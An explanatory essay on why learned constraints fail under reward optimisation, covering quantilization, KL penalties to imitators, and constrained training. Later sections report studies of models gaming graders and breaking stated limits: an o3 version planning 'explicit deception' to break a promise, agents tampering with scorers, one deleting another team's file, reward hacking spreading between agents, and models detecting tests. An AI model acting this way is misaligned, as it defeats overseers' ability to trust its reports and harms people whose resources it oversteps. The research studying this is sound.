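An agent might have a choice of ten routes across town that no instructor has ever driven. Five are permitted and save one to five minutes. The other five are forbidden, perhaps because they pass schools, and save six to ten. The learned constraint classifies nine of the ten correctly but wrongly allows the forbidden route that saves ten minutes. A driver who picked at random among the six allowed routes would break the rule one time in six. An agent that maximises the time saved would break it every time, although the constraint would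 score 90% in a test on these routes.

A constraint that is too strict does little harm. If the learner wrongly banned the best permitted route, the agent would take the next best and lose a minute. Maximising reward therefore exposes constraints that are too lenient but makes overly strict ones hard to notice.

Searching more widely makes this worse. If the constraint has an independent 10% chance of missing each forbidden route, an agent that considers five forbidden routes has a 41% chance of finding at least one that looks permitted, and an agent that considers fifty has a 99.5% chance. The example is a little unfair because every forbidden route in it is faster than every permitted one, but real rules tend to be like this, since nobody needs to forbid a route that is slower anyway.

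Learned rewards have the same weakness. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton with two reward functions, a "real" one and a simpler substitute. The two agreed closely on the behaviour of an untrained starting policy. As training on the substitute pushed the policy further from that starting point, the real reward eventually began to fall.

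The certified safe set avoids the problem by excluding everything outside the demonstrators' averages, but it also excludes most of the improvements. Researchers have looked for methods that let the agent move away from the demonstrations, but not too far.

### Copying as a safeguard

The most cautious option is not to optimise at all. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considers this in *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital. He describes a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do in its place and does that. It should never make an elaborate plan to seize power, for example, unless its user would. Christiano doesn't think a demonstrator's lack of skill rules out the idea, because the machine could copy a person helped by another AI system.

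Imitation becomes a problem when the machine can't do what the person does. In Christiano's example, a person stacks blocks successfully in 95% of trials, taking about three seconds, and knocks the pile over in the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over almost exactly as a person does. Under many natural definitions of a good copy, the robot copies the person best by knocking the blocks over every time, because that is the only human behaviour it can closely match. The user wants slow, successful stacking, which no person demonstrated.

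The same thing could happen with a constraint. Suppose an instructor stops smoothly at a stop sign 95% of the time and rolls through it the other 5%. A machine whose brakes can only stop it with a jolt would resemble him most closely by rolling through every time. It would always break the rule, even though it only did things he had sometimes done himself.

One participant in the online discussion *Just Imitate Humans?* objects that a good enough predictor would learn every human skill it can. The objection is fair for a machine with at least human abilities, but the robot couldn't stack quickly. Christiano concludes that it is sensible to fall back on maximisation, but still hopes to repair imitation because maximisation has its own problems.

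Imitating people may still be safer when avoiding the worst outcomes matters most. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject six arguments that a very capable imitator of humans could cause human extinction, including one by Christiano. But safe imitation doesn't help a designer who wants the agent to outperform its demonstrators.

### Choosing from the best of what people do

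Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a compromise called quantilization. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of an agent that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Quantilization limits how hard such an agent can search.

It starts with the distribution of actions that people would take, $p_D$, and ranks those actions by expected reward. It keeps the top fraction $q$, measured by how often people take them, and picks from that fraction at random, in the same proportions as people do. No action then becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was. If $h(a) \ge 0$ is the harm from action $a$ and $p_q$ is the quantilizer's distribution,

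$$p_q(a) \le \frac{p_D(a)}{q} \quad\text{and so}\quad \sum_a p_q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a p_D(a)\,h(a).$$

At $q = 1$ the quantilizer imitates people, and as $q$ approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser over the actions people take. Suppose the expected harm from human actions is 0.001 and the quantilizer samples from the top 1% of them ($q = 0.01$). Its expected harm is then at most $0.001/0.01 = 0.1$. If harm means breaking a rule, people break it once in a thousand actions and the quantilizer at most once in ten. It breaks the rule that often only if every rule-breaking action ranks in the top 1%, which is plausible when breaking the rule earns a high reward. At $q = 0.001$ the bound rises to 1 and no longer gives any protection.

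The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful, only that people rarely take them. According to the post *When to use quantilization*, Taylor also proved that quantilizing earns the most reward possible under a given cap on how much likelier any action may become.

Quantilizing can also recover rare good behaviour. If the instructor drives fast and smoothly in one of every twenty recorded stretches, a learner that copied only his most common action would miss that habit. A quantilizer that ranks stretches by speed and keeps the top 5% would drive that way all the time.

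The bound multiplies when the agent does this repeatedly, so two successive choices at $q = 0.01$ can make a run 10,000 times as likely as it is among people. To keep the original bound, the agent has to choose among whole journeys, but then it gains much less. If a journey has twenty stretches, each with an independent 5% chance of being fast and smooth, the average journey has one such stretch, and the top 1% of journeys have mostly four or five. A journey that is fast and smooth throughout is so rare that the quantilizer will practically never choose it.

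An action that people never take keeps a probability of zero at every $q$, so a quantilizer can't produce a blend that no demonstrator would. The post *When to use quantilization* says that the method suits tasks where being somewhat better than a human is enough, but that even a small multiple of human risk may be too much when actions can do astronomical harm.

### When the penalty measures distance from the wrong thing

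In practice, developers more often charge the agent for departing from an imitation policy. Language models usually learn this way, with a penalty for moving away from the base model that predicts human text. The penalty is usually a Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in the driving system that used half an hour of human recordings, but with the two policies swapped. For a single decision, if $\beta$ is the imitator and $\pi$ the agent,

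$$D(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}.$$

The order of the two policies in the penalty matters for safety. If the imitator never mounts the pavement and the agent does so one time in ten, the driving system's version of the penalty is only 0.105 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). The version above is infinite, because it divides by the imitator's zero probability of mounting the pavement. A quantilizer that keeps the top fraction $q$ is $\log(1/q)$ nats away from the policy it samples from, which is 4.6 nats for $q = 0.01$.

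Keeping the agent close to an imitator of a trusted person rules out anything the imitator would never do, but Cohen and colleagues show that it can still allow things the person would never do. The designer wants the agent to stay close to the person but can only measure its distance from the imitator. Suppose the person never crosses a solid white line, and the imitator, having seen limited data, gives crossing it a probability of 1%. The imitator is then only 0.01 nats from the person. An agent that crosses the line 10% of the time is just 0.14 nats from the imitator, but infinitely far from the person.

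A careful imitator is uncertain what the person would do in an unfamiliar situation, so it has to assign some probability to behaviour the person would never choose. An agent seeking reward can then pick out that behaviour and make it common.

The group's main theorem describes how small the penalty for this can be. It assumes an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of the person's behaviour and halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it. One explanation of the instructor might be "he drives carefully", and another "he drives carefully until it hails, and from then on takes the fastest route whatever the rules". If the extra clause takes 20 bits, the second explanation starts out about a million times less likely than the first.

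If it never hails in the recordings, both explanations predict them equally well, so no amount of driving in dry weather changes the ratio. When it does hail, the agent can follow the second explanation, and this counts for about 14 nats in total against the constraint, however long it drives that way. The argument works for any simple event that has never happened before, as long as the reward-seeking behaviour is also simple to describe.

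More recordings help surprisingly little. As they accumulate, they cover the simplest events, so the simplest event not yet recorded takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues proved that the length of that description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They point out that developers of self-driving cars keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. Half an hour of recordings would leave far more situations unprecedented than those datasets do.

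### The teacher who said nothing

No real system is an idealised imitator, so the group tested the idea on Mixtral, an openly available language model trained to predict text. Mixtral and an agent continued a conversation between a teacher and a student, with Mixtral writing the student's lines and the agent writing the teacher's. The agent earned a reward between 0 and 1 for each student reply, depending on how positive a separate program judged the reply to be. The conversation stopped after 256 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Over the whole conversation, the agent could move at most 10 or 20 nats away from what Mixtral would have written for the teacher.

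With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Short turns left room for more of them, so silence earned a high total reward. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. It used most of its 20 nats in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral gave continued silence a high probability, so staying silent used almost none of the remaining allowance. With 10 nats, the agent did this less reliably.

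Another language model compared pairs of conversations and chose Mixtral's own teacher over the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time. It chose the 10-nat agent over the 20-nat agent 82.3% of the time, so a larger allowance made the teaching worse.

Roughly speaking, an agent 10 nats from the imitator may settle on behaviour that the imitator would produce once in 22,000 tries. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral but moved more than 10 nats from the people whose writing Mixtral had learned to predict.

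The group did only seven training runs and discarded one in which the agent had learned too little. They also acknowledge that the result doesn't confirm every step of the theory, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its being the best way to earn reward. But it does demonstrate the step that matters most for learned constraints, which is that a small allowance was enough to turn a human-like policy into one no human teacher would follow.

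### An imitator that asks for help

Their remedy is a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns:

$$\beta_{\text{pess}}(a) = \min_{\nu \,\in\, \text{plausible}} \nu(a).$$

Suppose three plausible explanations of the instructor's behaviour put the probability of crossing the white line at 0.3, 0.2 and 0, and the probability of staying behind it at 0.7, 0.8 and 1. The pessimistic imitator uses the lowest probability for each action, which is 0 for crossing and 0.7 for staying behind. The remaining 0.3 is the probability that the agent asks for help.

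If the true explanation is in the plausible set, which the theory guarantees with high probability, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. Any agent within 10 nats of this imitator is then also within 10 nats of the person, and it cannot take any action that the person would never take. Requests for help become rare over time, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite.

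Nobody has a practical version of this imitator. Cohen and colleagues also say that preventing radically inhuman behaviour could limit how far an agent can surpass people. A blend that every demonstrator overlooked has a true probability of zero, so this agent wouldn't use it unless someone suggested it when the agent asked for help.

### Models that know the limit and break it

In all these examples, the agent goes wrong because it hasn't accurately learned what people would allow. Recent language models, by contrast, often break limits that they have learned correctly.

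In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether models do what their developers want or what they believe their grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers during training. It usually rewards what the developers want, so good behaviour doesn't reveal which one the model follows. The group therefore trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and leaders at OpenAI who want honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

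Each copy then took a programming test in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. Keeping the promise meant failing the task. The table shows how often versions of OpenAI's o3 model broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

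The late version's behaviour depended far more on its beliefs about the grader. In one transcript, which the group chose as a striking case, it recalled that leadership disapproves of broken promises but judged that the grader would want the task finished. It described its plan as "explicit deception" and then used the tool. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify reports, and in harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks.

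These versions came from a training run without safety training, so the percentages don't describe a product that people use. The trend during training is more worrying than any single figure. Højmark and colleagues argue that pleasing the grader earns reward in almost any task, and that training can't penalise it as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour. They also studied a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. In a task about programming style, the original model's beliefs about the grader shifted its choices by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 86 for the cheating version. They cite two studies from 2025 in which training on open cheating led models to misbehave in other situations.

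In the 2018 design, a constraint can therefore fail even after the learner has inferred it correctly. If the penalty for breaking the constraint reaches the model through a grader, the model may learn to optimise for the grader's score. It would then follow the constraint only where it predicts that its behaviour will be graded.

### From 0.8% to 62.8%

Models differ widely in how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, tests AI agents for this across 20 models and averages each model's results over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the high end, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

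Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. It did better on its measured goal by sacrificing something the measure left out, much as a driver can save time by going fast enough to make a passenger carsick.

Cheating rates differ nearly eightyfold between models, which suggests that cheating isn't an unavoidable result of training on reward. Rates also differ between models from the same company. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, although these estimates are very uncertain (the range for the newer model is 1.2% to 7.8%). After investigating cybersecurity incidents that involved its models, Anthropic reported a similar improvement. It found that biased reasoning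 had become less common from one model to the next, and suspects that changes to the training environments are responsible. It also says that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

A low rate is still hard to interpret, because it could come from a model that stays within limits or from one that detects tests. A model that follows its grader will behave well in a test if it predicts that the test rewards good behaviour. Højmark and colleagues found transcripts in which models treated a choice between grader and user as a test.

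How often an agent cheats can also depend on what other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents from six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A designer who tests agents one at a time could therefore badly underestimate how often they will cheat in a team.

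Much of this cheating happens even though the models know the rules. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating in its cybersecurity tests when it leaves the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. In 72% of the cases where a model cheated, it had written out a reason for doing so, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026).

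These tests give only indirect evidence about constraints learned from demonstrations, because most of them used limits that were stated in words or easy to guess. A good score shows that a model keeps such limits under test conditions, but not that it could infer an unstated one from recordings. A high cheating rate doesn't show that a limit learned from demonstrations would fail either, since a model trained on thousands of recordings of people keeping a rule might follow it more reliably than a rule in its instructions. Researchers could test this by teaching one model a rule through examples and another the same rule through instructions, then increasing the reward for breaking it.

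### Should a violation have a price?

In Pac-Man, no ghost was worth more than 200 points, so Noothigattu and colleagues could find a high enough weight $\lambda$ and keep it fixed. An open-ended task has no such ceiling. Suppose the penalty for a violation is equivalent to 600 points, and the best violation an agent can find earns 200. The agent obeys the rule. A more capable agent, trained with the same weight, finds a plan that breaks the rule and earns 1,000, so the penalty is now too small to deter it. A weight tested on one agent may therefore fail to restrain a more capable one.

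Cohen and colleagues ran into this problem in their own experiment. They first tried a fixed penalty for departing from Mixtral, but once the agent found a rewarding enough strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything. They therefore set a fixed limit on how far the agent could depart from Mixtral, however large the reward.

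There is a common way to get a firm limit out of a weight, which is to let the weight adjust itself. Many algorithms for constrained Markov decision processes give each cost a price $\kappa$ and update it during training:

$$\kappa \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \kappa + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\},$$

where $J_c(\pi)$ is the policy's average cost, $d$ is its ceiling and $\eta$ is a small step size. If a better plan tempts the agent over the ceiling, the price rises until the plan no longer pays. This deals with the fixed price, but the algorithm has to measure $J_c$ using the learned constraint. The forbidden route that looks permitted adds nothing to the measured cost, so the price never rises.

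A hard constraint can be worse than a penalty when the learner is unsure which routes are forbidden. Suppose the learner estimates a 30% chance that a route saving ten minutes is forbidden. If the hard constraint excludes only routes that are more likely than not to be forbidden, the agent can take this one without penalty. An agent penalised 100 minutes per violation would expect to lose 30 minutes, so it would avoid the route, but it would take the route if it saved 40 minutes. To get the benefit of a hard constraint, the designer has to set the threshold for exclusion much lower, say at 5%, and accept that the agent will also avoid many permitted routes.

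Some rules need exceptions. A careful driver may cross a white line to avoid hitting a child. A penalty suits such rules if the possible gains from breaking them are bounded and the designer knows roughly how large they are. A hard limit is better where a single violation would be unacceptable and the agent can always avoid one. It is safest to enforce that limit outside the trained policy, as with the list of legal moves that AlphaGo Zero had to choose from.

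When nobody has written the limits down, the agent's own search can help find errors in the constraint. In the ten-route example, the instructor doesn't need to check every route. The agent proposes the route it ranks highest, the instructor rejects it, and the agent then proposes the five-minute route, which is permitted. With fifty forbidden routes and a constraint that misses a tenth of them, the agent needs to ask about six questions on average, because the missed routes rank highest and come up first.

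This works only if the agent can ask before it acts and the instructor recognises a violation when he sees one. Also, if the agent earns reward whenever he approves a proposal, training may teach it to describe the route past the school in a way he will accept.
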